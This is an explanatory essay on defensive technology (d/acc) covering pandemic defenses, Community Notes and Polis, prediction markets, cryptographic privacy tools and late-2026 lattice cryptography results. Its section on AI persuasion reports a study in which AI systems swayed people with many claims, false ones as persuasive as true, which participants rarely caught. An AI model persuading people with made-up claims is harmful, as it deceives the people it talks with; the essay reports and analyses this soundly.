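A well-made N95 mask filters at least 95 percent of the particles used to test it, but air leaks around the edges if it fits badly. The largest randomized trial of masks for Covid, in 600 Bangladeshi villages, raised mask wearing from 13 to 42 percent of people and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. If the effect grows in proportion to mask wearing, moving everyone from no mask to the cloth and surgical masks used in the trial would reduce these infections by roughly a third. Better masks should reduce them further if people wear them.

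Esvelt is mainly worried about a disease so deadly that the people who run power stations and deliver food stay home. He wants them to have powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask and should be comfortable enough to wear all day. He estimates that about a tenth of the US population does work that can't stop, and that buying enough respirators for a seventh of the population and planning the distribution would cost less than $300 a person. Hospitals already use powered respirators, but in 2022 nobody made one that met his requirements.

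### Fast vaccines

A vaccine trains the immune system before infection, and scientists can now design one within a day of reading a virus's genome. Making, testing and distributing it takes much longer. Regulators authorized the first Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use, which no other defense in this section can match.

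Governments have since aimed for 100 days. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that this would still be much too slow. The omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced, and a virus released in several places at once would have a head start. His point is strongest for the most contagious diseases. Omicron was also unusually mild for many people because of earlier vaccination or infection, so it is a better guide to how fast a new virus could spread than to how much harm it could do.

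The US government weakened this defense in August 2025, when it canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other type. The open-source vaccines that Buterin favors are much less developed. The group RaDVaC has published recipes for a nasal vaccine since 2020, and some volunteers have made and taken it, but no large controlled trial has shown that it prevents disease.

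### What the defenses could do together

In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagined an outbreak in 2042 that "disappeared" within two months. Filters had already reduced transmission heavily, and 60 percent of people wore a mask when a pocket tester detected the virus and stayed home if they were infected. Simple arithmetic shows when this would work. Let R₀ be the number of people each case infects without any defenses, a the share of transmission that clean air prevents, c the share of people who take further measures, and m the share of their own transmission that those measures prevent:

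R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − c × m)

An outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. The table assumes that clean air halves transmission and that the further measures prevent 70 percent.

| Defenses | A pathogen that starts at 3 | A pathogen that starts at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 10 |
| Clean air | 1.5 | 5 |
| Clean air, and 60% of people take further measures | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| Clean air, and everyone takes further measures | 0.45 | 1.5 |

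These defenses would stop the first pathogen, which resembles the original strain of Covid. At a reproduction number of 0.87, one imported case would lead to about eight cases in total, including itself. Clean air would also reduce the share of people who need to take the further measures from 95 percent to 48 percent.

The same defenses fail against the second pathogen even if everyone cooperates. At an R of 2.9, one case leads to about 42,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each round takes five days, that round ends on day 50, when a 100-day vaccine is still 50 days away. Buterin's scenario could still work with better equipment, since slowing the outbreak would also allow more time for a vaccine to arrive. At an R of 1.2, one case would lead to only about 38 new cases in the round that ends on day 100.

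These assumptions are optimistic. Halving all transmission is hard because much of it happens at home. If 40 percent happens there, clean air in all other buildings would have to prevent five sixths of the transmission in them. If clean air prevents only 20 percent of all transmission, the first pathogen's reproduction number ends up near 1.4 and it keeps spreading. The formula also assumes that people who cooperate and people who don't are evenly mixed. In a town where hardly anyone cooperates, the number stays close to 1.5. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the protection that masks give their wearers.

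### Open recipes and secret lists

Esvelt and Buterin both favor far-ultraviolet light, better masks and early detection, and both prefer defenses that work without lockdowns. They disagree most about information.

Buterin thinks people should be able to inspect and copy what protects them. He describes resistance to public scrutiny in biotechnology as a mild but harmful form of central control. Balvi, a fund he backs for pandemic defenses, has insisted on open-source projects. Esvelt begins with "delay", keeping the most dangerous knowledge from spreading while others build defenses. He wants a treaty against experiments that would identify viruses able to cause pandemics. He also wants scientists who discover a threat to report it privately to a screening service instead of publishing it. The service would mix the threat with decoys so that its list didn't reveal which entries were real.

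Publishing the design of an air filter carries almost no risk, because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone defeat it. Publishing the design of a vaccine is riskier, because a capable attacker could study it and try to get around it. A screening list would be least useful if everyone could read it. Buterin's preference for open recipes therefore suits general defenses better than those aimed at a particular pathogen.

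The measures also differ in how much people can do without a central institution.

| Defense | What people can do on their own | What needs an institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | Very little | Binding rules, a protected database, inspections |
| Wastewater sequencing | Take and analyze local samples | Access to airports, shared data, steady funding |
| Clean air | Buy or build filters | Safety limits for ultraviolet light, building codes |
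| Masks | Buy and wear them | Stockpiles for essential workers |
| Vaccines | Follow an open recipe, in principle | Clinical trials, quality control, mass production |

Clean air and masks fit d/acc best, while screening DNA orders fits it worst because it relies on central control. Cryptography reduces this conflict. SecureDNA's design lets a central service check an order without being able to read it, so the operator can block a dangerous sequence without learning a customer's trade secrets, though someone still has to decide which sequences to block.

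### Slow pathogens and deliberate evasion

All five defenses work less well against a disease that people don't notice. HIV spread for years before doctors recognized AIDS, and it had killed about 36 million people by the time Esvelt wrote. In the worked example, 60 percent of people take precautions because they know there is an outbreak. If an infection causes no symptoms for years, hardly anyone will take precautions, and the first pathogen's reproduction number will stay at 1.5. Filters do nothing against a virus that spreads through sex or blood, and there is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work.

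Esvelt proposes untargeted sequencing, which doesn't depend on anyone falling ill. He says it can reliably detect any threat that grows exponentially. That claim is too strong for wastewater sampling alone, because some viruses may barely reach the sewage, but he also suggests sampling flight crews and hospital patients. A virus that spreads slowly gives defenders more time. If scientists managed to make a vaccine, they could distribute it faster than the virus spreads.

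An intelligent attacker could also choose a pathogen to evade existing defenses. Tests and vaccines are vulnerable to this because they target particular features of a germ. Filters and respirators are much harder to evade because they block particles of a given size, whatever is inside them. This is a good reason to put general defenses ahead of specific ones, but vaccines should not be neglected, since most outbreaks will continue to come from nature.

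### November 2023 and late 2026

When Buterin published his first essay, all five defenses existed in some form. Most large DNA suppliers screened their orders voluntarily, and the White House had just asked officials to write a screening framework. Wastewater programs tracked Covid and a few other known diseases. Filters and N95 masks were cheap, far-ultraviolet lamps were available but expensive, and mRNA vaccines had worked on an enormous scale.

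Three years later, screening has changed most, though the American rule is still being phased in and applies only to federally funded research. Untargeted sequencing works in pilot programs. Filters work wherever they are installed, but no trial has yet shown convincingly whether far-ultraviolet light prevents infections in ordinary buildings. Vaccine technology has improved, but American public funding for its fastest form has shrunk.

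Much of the newest funding is going to central institutions. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

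## Can false information be countered without central control of content?

Defending against false information is harder than defending against hackers because people often disagree about who the attacker is. As a result, anyone with the power to remove false posts can also silence one side of a dispute over a vaccine or an election.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* lists three main ways to correct falsehoods on a large scale: professional fact-checkers, enforcement by platforms, and crowds of volunteers. Fact-checkers and platforms can misjudge open questions, and their mistakes affect everyone at once. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the Covid virus was man-made, and in May it dropped the rule because investigators were still looking into the virus's origin. Supporters of d/acc prefer crowds, but a crowd can also be wrong, and its majority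 can bully everyone else. The methods below are meant to get useful judgments from large groups without simply counting votes.

### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Volunteers on X write short notes, usually with a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the public sees only the notes that pass this rating process. An early version required 84 percent of ratings to be favorable, so a large enough group of like-minded people could get a note published.

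Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, described the method that replaced it. The software counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and it predicts each rating with this formula:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term accounts for shared viewpoint by multiplying the rater's and the note's positions on the same scale of opinion. It raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

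The software infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, without being given anyone's political affiliation. It adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate alike close together on the scale. The fitting also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoint, so a note gets credit for general helpfulness only when shared viewpoint can't explain its support. X displays the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

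Suppose two notes get 100 ratings each. Left-leaning raters are at −1 on the scale and right-leaning raters at +1, nobody is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.30.

| | Partisan note | Cross-party note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 81 of 90 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 1 of 10 (10%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 82% | 78% |
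| Note's position on the scale (f_n) | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| General helpfulness (i_n) | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Does X display it? | No | Yes |

The partisan note would win a simple vote. But the best fit explains most of its support by viewpoint: the prediction is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.90 for a left-leaning rater and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.10 for a right-leaning one. That leaves a general helpfulness of 0.20, half of what the note needs. (The example ignores the penalties, which lower scores, especially for notes with few ratings.)

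This method measures agreement, not truth. If most of one camp believes a falsehood, an accurate correction may never appear. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also points out that X still uses a single scale of opinion. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second scale, it barely improved the predictions, but their raters were all in the United States. A single scale may work badly in a country divided by religion or language as well as by party.

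### What the notes achieve

In an April 2022 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a misleading post with a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post than users who saw it alone. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old voting rule. The team used the earlier survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers also worked for Twitter. Outside researchers have found the notes reliable on at least one contentious subject, Covid vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97 percent of the vaccine notes they checked to be entirely accurate.

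Notes also reduce sharing, but they usually arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. The study compared each post that got a note with a blend of similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts by 46 percent after they appeared, but by only 11.6 percent over a post's whole life. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. If notes had appeared halfway through the reposts and worked equally well, they would have prevented 23 percent.

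Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found an even larger drop of 62 percent after a note appeared. They also found that a typical post got half of its reposts in about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. X displayed only 10.1 percent of the notes people wrote. Some of the others should not have been displayed, but many never attracted enough raters.

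### When AI writes the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI help write notes while only humans rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a year later X was displaying 86 percent more notes a day. They run the system for X. Their own AI writer, which uses Grok models, wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026. No human had proposed a note on 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note.

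Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that AI adds to human effort, but it may also replace some of that effort. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. Some volunteers may see little point in writing a note when a machine has already written one.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X. They had helped X's team write the original proposal, so they weren't complete outsiders, but they published their method. Their AI wrote 1,614 notes over three months. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all scored these notes higher on average than human notes on the same posts, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Yet X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones.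 One reason is that X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject where people will probably need more help.

X trains its AI note writer on what raters have liked before. This rewards notes that both sides accept, which are usually but not necessarily accurate. Influence is also concentrated, because one company now owns the platform, runs the ranking and writes more than half of the displayed notes. Indicator complains that a power meant for ordinary users has passed to a tiny group of people who run bots.

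The open code and data are a partial safeguard. *Request a Note* (2025) used them to recalculate the status of each note and matched X's published result 99.7 percent of the time. Outsiders could notice if X secretly overrode the raters, but they couldn't prevent X from changing the rules openly.

### Finding agreement with Polis

Polis, a consultation tool that Buterin classes as "democracy acceleration", uses a similar idea to find agreement on policy. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which makes quarrels less likely. The software groups people with similar votes and highlights statements that win support in every group. Community Notes instead places raters on a continuous scale.

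Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers lacked taxi licenses. Participants soon split into a camp for Uber and a camp against it. Because only statements with support from both camps rose to the top, people began writing ones that their opponents could accept. They eventually agreed widely on insurance for passengers and on using the dispute to improve ordinary taxis. In 2016 the government adopted rules that let licensed drivers find passengers through apps without having to drive yellow cars.

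The consultation gave officials a compromise they could turn into rules, but it didn't settle the conflict with Uber, which suspended its service for two months in 2017. The participants were volunteers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the Taiwanese public wanted. Polis works best when people want a solution, and it offers less protection against someone who joins only to disrupt the discussion.

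### Turning bets into probabilities

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent sells, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is a rough estimate of the probability, and people who risk more money have more influence on it.

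The estimate is worse for unlikely events. If a contract on something nearly impossible costs 4 cents and settles in a year, a skeptic has to tie up 96 cents to earn 4, a return of about 4 percent. Unless the market pays interest, she could earn about as much from a savings account, so she has little reason to bet and the price stays too high.

Prediction markets have a good but disputed record on elections. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared a small academic market in Iowa with 964 polls from five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and isn't a forecast. When they corrected the polls for predictable shifts during a campaign, the polls did better than the market.

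Buterin said these markets have a major flaw, low trading volume on all but the most prominent events, and suggested that AI traders could help. Markets with little trading are also easier to manipulate. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 online markets and still found an effect on prices 60 days later, though it had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders and more volume were less affected. A propagandist would therefore have the most success on obscure questions, where readers have few other sources to check the price against.

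Markets also need an outcome that everyone accepts, so they are unlikely to settle moral questions such as whether a war is just. Even simpler questions can be disputed. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit by a certain date. He appeared in a jacket that many news outlets called a suit, but holders of a cryptocurrency token voted that it wasn't one.

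### AI persuasion

AI may produce persuasive falsehoods faster than any of these methods can respond. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the minds of paid volunteers in Britain by text chat. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

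The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it says. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

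This is a problem for Community Notes, because its raters also have to notice falsehoods. They have some advantages over Hackenburg's participants, since they can take their time and check a note's sources. But volunteers can't attach notes to private conversations. Buterin has suggested building something like Community Notes into browsers to cover the whole internet. Such a tool would probably have to rely on AI to keep up with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and users would then depend on whoever supplied the AI.

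When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the shift in opinion caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes chatting with a stranger about policy. The results are good evidence that AI can persuade people in a conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can permanently change a country's politics.

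### Coordinated fake accounts

Attackers can use fake accounts to manipulate the ratings. In the worked example, 14 new right-leaning accounts that rated the cross-party note unhelpful would cut its support on the right from 76 to 59 percent and lower its general helpfulness to just below 0.40. Eight such accounts could get the partisan note displayed by rating it helpful. The attacker would first have to give the accounts a convincing history of right-leaning ratings, which AI makes easier.

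X has several defenses against this. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings too often disagreed with the final result, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists later additions, including a check for groups of accounts that rate together. These defenses make an attack harder, but they can also exclude honest people with unusual opinions. Cryptographic proof that each account belongs to a different person would help more, if it can be made private.

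### What central moderation does better

The platform is in the best position to remove fake accounts because only it can see the phone numbers, devices and network addresses that connect them. Removal can also work on a large scale. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts, and Stefan McCabe and colleagues later found that the circulation of misinformation on the site fell. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the bans from that of other events at the time.

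A platform can also act before a post spreads, while a note has to wait for raters. The delay matters most when a post could get someone killed. In Myanmar, military officers used fake Facebook accounts to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. Facebook removed many of their pages in 2018, after more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country. A system that waits for agreement between camps would have helped little there, because much of the majority shared the hatred and few Rohingya could have rated notes.

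Crowds also rely on professional fact-checkers for evidence. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that notes about already documented falsehoods were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other notes. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking because volunteers are free, the volunteers may have fewer fact-checks to cite.

However, many people don't trust professional fact-checkers, and even an accurate correction does little good if readers dismiss it. Chuai and colleagues cite surveys in which half of US adults, and 70 percent of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

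Under Buterin's distinction, fraud, direct incitement to violence and networks of fake accounts are closer to cyber defense, because most people can agree on who the attacker is. This suggests that platforms should remove them, while Community Notes is better suited to disputed claims. Somebody still has to decide which posts count as incitement, and a government that wants to silence its critics will try to stretch the definition, so removals need clear rules and a right of appeal.

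### How far these tools have spread

In November 2023, Community Notes was active in dozens of countries, but no other large platform had copied it. Taiwan had been using Polis for eight years. Prediction markets were small, though Buterin had found one useful for following the struggle over Sam Altman's job at OpenAI.

By late 2026 Meta, TikTok and YouTube had all adopted systems similar to Community Notes. Meta also ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States, while TikTok kept its own. There is much less evidence about how well these newer systems work. Meta said in September 2025 that contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that it had published 6 percent of them, which is very few for services with billions of users. Prediction markets have grown much faster, reaching billions of dollars in trades a month by late 2025, but much of that money was on sports.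 Polis is still used mainly for occasional consultations, which matter only when officials agree to act on the results.

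## Can cryptography provide safety without surveillance?

A website for adults needs to know that a visitor is over 18, but not her date of birth. Many services ask for a photo of an identity document, which contains far more information than they need and which they then have to protect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to dispute a decision about their age.

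Cryptographers aim to improve on surveillance by checking the one fact that safety requires and revealing nothing else. Four tools each do part of this.

### What each tool guarantees and costs

Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that a zero-knowledge proof replaces a trusted middleman who looks at someone's data and confirms to others that it is correct. In the simplest kind, the prover commits to a scrambled version of her data, and the checker randomly picks one of two questions about it. Someone with the right data can answer either question, but a cheat can prepare for only one. A cheat therefore has a one in two chance of passing one round and less than a one in a trillion chance of passing 40. The prover scrambles the data afresh each round, so her answers reveal only that the data is correct. In modern systems, the prover computes the questions from her own commitments in a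 way she can't control, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google reported in 2024 that a phone could prove a fact from a digital driving license in about a second.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A clinic could encrypt a scan and have a cloud company run a diagnostic model on it, and only the clinic could decrypt the result. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, writes that the company's computer gets no information about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values unless someone breaks the cryptography. But encrypted computation is often thousands of times slower than ordinary computation. Kun helps build Google's tool for converting programs to run on encrypted data, and its published examples are four small models, none comparable to a chatbot.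 Apple uses the method for narrower tasks, such as looking up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the directory.

Organizations can also compute a joint result without pooling their data. Suppose two clinics with 12 and 30 cases want to know their total. They use two servers with different owners and keep only the last three digits of every sum. The first clinic splits 12 into 731 and 281, which add up to 1,012. The second splits 30 into 404 and 626. Each clinic sends one piece to each server, and each piece alone looks random. The servers add the pieces they receive and publish 135 and 907, which sum to 1,042, or 42 after dropping the extra digit. The clinics' numbers stay secret as long as the two servers don't share their pieces with each other. Adding is fast, but multiplying requires the servers to exchange messages, so complicated calculations are slow. In 2017, more than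 100 employers in Boston used this technique to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls.

But hiding the inputs doesn't keep them private if a participant can work them out from the answer. In this example, the first clinic can subtract its own 12 from 42 and learn the other's figure.

Differential privacy deals with that problem by adding random noise. In a survey about drug use, each person could secretly flip a coin, answer truthfully on heads, and on tails let a second flip decide the answer. Users then say yes three quarters of the time and non-users one quarter, so a yes is only weak evidence that someone uses drugs. If 30 percent say yes, the researcher can still estimate that 2 × (30 − 25) = 10 percent use drugs. Formally, differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor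 of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In this survey the factor is 3, which makes ε about 1.1. The noise also makes the estimate less accurate. With 10 percent of people using drugs, the survey needs about nine times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct survey that everyone answered honestly. The US Census Bureau added noise of this kind to its 2020 results. In 2025 Google trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy and found it about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier.

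### One passport, one account

Buterin's example of a forum that gives each citizen one vote shows how a proof works in practice. Modern passports have a chip that stores the holder's name, birth date, nationality and photo. The chip also stores the issuing state's digital signature, which becomes invalid if a single letter of the data is changed.

1. The user's phone reads the chip.
2. The forum sends the phone its own name and today's date.
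3. The phone computes a tag by scrambling the passport's data together with the forum's name. It then proves that the data has a valid signature from a given country, that the passport hasn't expired, that the birth date is at least 18 years ago, and that the tag is correct.
4. The forum checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list of members. If the tag is new, the user gets an account.

The same passport always produces the same tag at this forum, so a second attempt to join fails. The tag looks unrelated at another site, which stops the two sites from matching their members. The forum never receives the user's name or birth date.

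This is a form of proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human being, without revealing who that person is. It would make fake raters much harder to create, because someone who needed eight new accounts to push through a partisan Community Note would have to get eight passports.

### Who still has to be trusted

The issuing state can cheat by printing passports for people who don't exist. It may also be able to unmask users. If the tag depends only on data in the passport, a state that keeps a copy of that data can compute every citizen's tag and check it against the forum's list.

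Adding a secret stored only on the user's phone would prevent this, but anyone who lost their phone would lose their identity too unless someone else could restore it, and whoever can restore an identity can also steal it. Buterin has long recommended "social recovery," in which, for example, three of five chosen friends or institutions can approve a new key. Users still have to trust others, but the trust is spread among several parties. Replacement passports cause a related problem because they contain new data, which produces a new tag. The forum has to either risk letting people join twice or find another way to connect the two documents.

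A malicious app could copy the passport data while reading it, and a hotel that once scanned the chip could use the data to make proofs in the guest's name. As safeguards, some chips can prove they are the original, and an app can compare the user's face with the stored photo. The face check works only if the phone's software is genuine, which in practice usually means trusting Apple or Google.

### Age checks and digital identity

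Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet app in 2025, with the dating service Bumble as an early partner, and released the code for others to use. That year, the European Commission began testing an age-check app with five countries. Its first version relied mainly on single-use age certificates. Two websites can't use these certificates to link a person's visits, but a website and the issuer could if both kept records and combined them.

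Most age checks are cruder. Since July 2025 Britain has required pornography sites to verify users' ages, which they commonly do by estimating age from a face, checking a credit card or examining an identity document.

World, co-founded by Sam Altman, proves personhood by scanning people's irises. It had verified more than 15 million people by the end of 2025. It splits each encoded iris among several organizations, which can jointly check whether a person has registered before. Members then log in using zero-knowledge proofs. Regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have halted the scans over data protection concerns. Iris scans work for people without passports, but people can't change their irises if the data leaks.

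### Private use of AI

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell a doctor, and the provider can usually link each conversation to the customer who paid for it. In the February 2026 post that called for a positive direction in AI, Buterin said he wanted people to be able to use models privately. Coinspeaker reports that he favored running models on users' own devices, together with cryptographic proofs. Leading models are too large to run on personal devices, so the same month he and Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation proposed a way to pay for a remote model anonymously.

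A user deposits, say, $100 and, with each request, sends a proof that the deposit covers it. The provider gets paid but can't tell which requests come from the same person. To prevent anyone from spending a credit twice, the system makes each use reveal one point on a line that crosses the axis at the user's secret key. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single use doesn't give away the key. Spending the same credit again reveals a second point, which is enough to determine the line, so the user exposes their key and loses the deposit.

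The provider can still read the requests, and someone who pastes in her own medical records identifies herself. Homomorphic encryption would in principle let the provider process requests without reading them, but it is far too slow for a large model.

### Overseeing without seeing everything

In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues applied the same thinking to oversight and called it structured transparency. The group included Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose models of attack and defense were discussed earlier. They argued that information is hard to share safely because a recipient can copy it and useful facts usually come with private ones. A good arrangement would therefore hide the inputs, keep the output from revealing them, let people verify both, and prevent any one party from changing the rules.

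Suppose a regulator has secret questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a company has a secret model, but neither wants to share with the other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that Trask leads, tested a way to run such an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran the test in a sealed area of a chip, using a small public model in place of a secret one. The trial suggests that the method can work, but both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. The regulator also has to confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells, either through inspectors or with chips that cryptographically sign a record of what they run.

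### What a proof can't do

That last difficulty applies to cryptographic proofs in general. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a laboratory calculated its accident rate correctly from its records, but not that the staff recorded every accident. Similarly, a bribed passport clerk can create a false identity whose proofs are still valid.

Privacy also protects attackers. North Korean hackers laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In response, Buterin and four co-authors proposed "privacy pools" in 2023. Someone withdrawing money proves that it came from one of many approved deposits, without showing which, and honest users leave known stolen money out of the approved set. This works quite well against theft, because victims report it, but much less well against someone planning a biological attack, which may have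 no victims until it is carried out. An attacker could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and an AI provider that can't link them would have trouble noticing. D/acc's preference for private AI therefore weakens one of the safeguards that AI companies use now. Selective proofs also don't answer the argument for watching everyone, which is about people who would never volunteer a proof.

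Buterin himself argued in June 2025 that limiting each person to one identity creates a danger. People now escape pressure by keeping several accounts. If each person can have only one, an employer or government can demand the secret behind it and see everything that person has done. Poor people can also sell theirs. In 2023, traders in China were offering World identities from poorer countries for around $30 each, which would put eight fake raters at $240. Buterin would prefer several competing kinds of identity, with the cost of holding N identities rising roughly as N². Someone with a reason to want a second account could then afford one, but a thousand accounts would cost about a million times as much as one.

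### The announcements of late 2026

All but the simplest uses of these tools depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older methods that still protect much of the internet. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, with extra algebraic structure that makes the methods faster.

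On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. Cryptographers had expected growth closer to exponential. Ignoring all constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies 2^n by 2^1024, but multiplies n^(log₂ n) by only about two million.

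However, the new algorithm's constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are infeasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain strength by adding blocks while n stays at 256, whereas the new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to switch is the greater risk. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, sounds more alarmed. He wrote before publication that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but he was describing the theory and also considered the algorithm impractical.

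The theory still matters for anyone choosing cryptography to rely on for decades. Anthropic said in its announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic had already reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before, which removes much of its appeal.

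Homomorphic encryption is the privacy tool most at risk. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin thinks the result affects the efficient schemes, BFV and CKKS, but not GSW, which is very slow and uses unstructured lattices. The other tools would fail in different ways.

| Tool | What it relies on | What an attacker could do if that failed |
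| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, elliptic-curve type | Problems a large quantum computer could solve | Forge new proofs, but usually not extract secrets from old ones |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, hash type | Scrambling functions that the lattice result doesn't touch | Forge new proofs |
| Efficient homomorphic encryption | Structured lattices | Read data recorded years earlier |
| Computation split among parties | Parties that don't collude, and encrypted links between them | Collect the pieces and combine them |
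| Differential privacy | Unpredictable random numbers | Subtract the noise |

Buterin wants backups built on different mathematics, and his long-term hope is obfuscation, which encrypts a program so that anyone can run it without seeing how it works. It won't be ready soon. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026), the mainstream designs would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and a faster one is still infeasible.

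Two days after Anthropic's papers, the NSA (2026), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, then endorsed a faster move to the NIST standards.

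Neither government statement names a company, an algorithm or a result. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed on "a big deal" but couldn't give all the details yet, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Mowshowitz quotes him hinting at something worse than a break of a common form of RSA.

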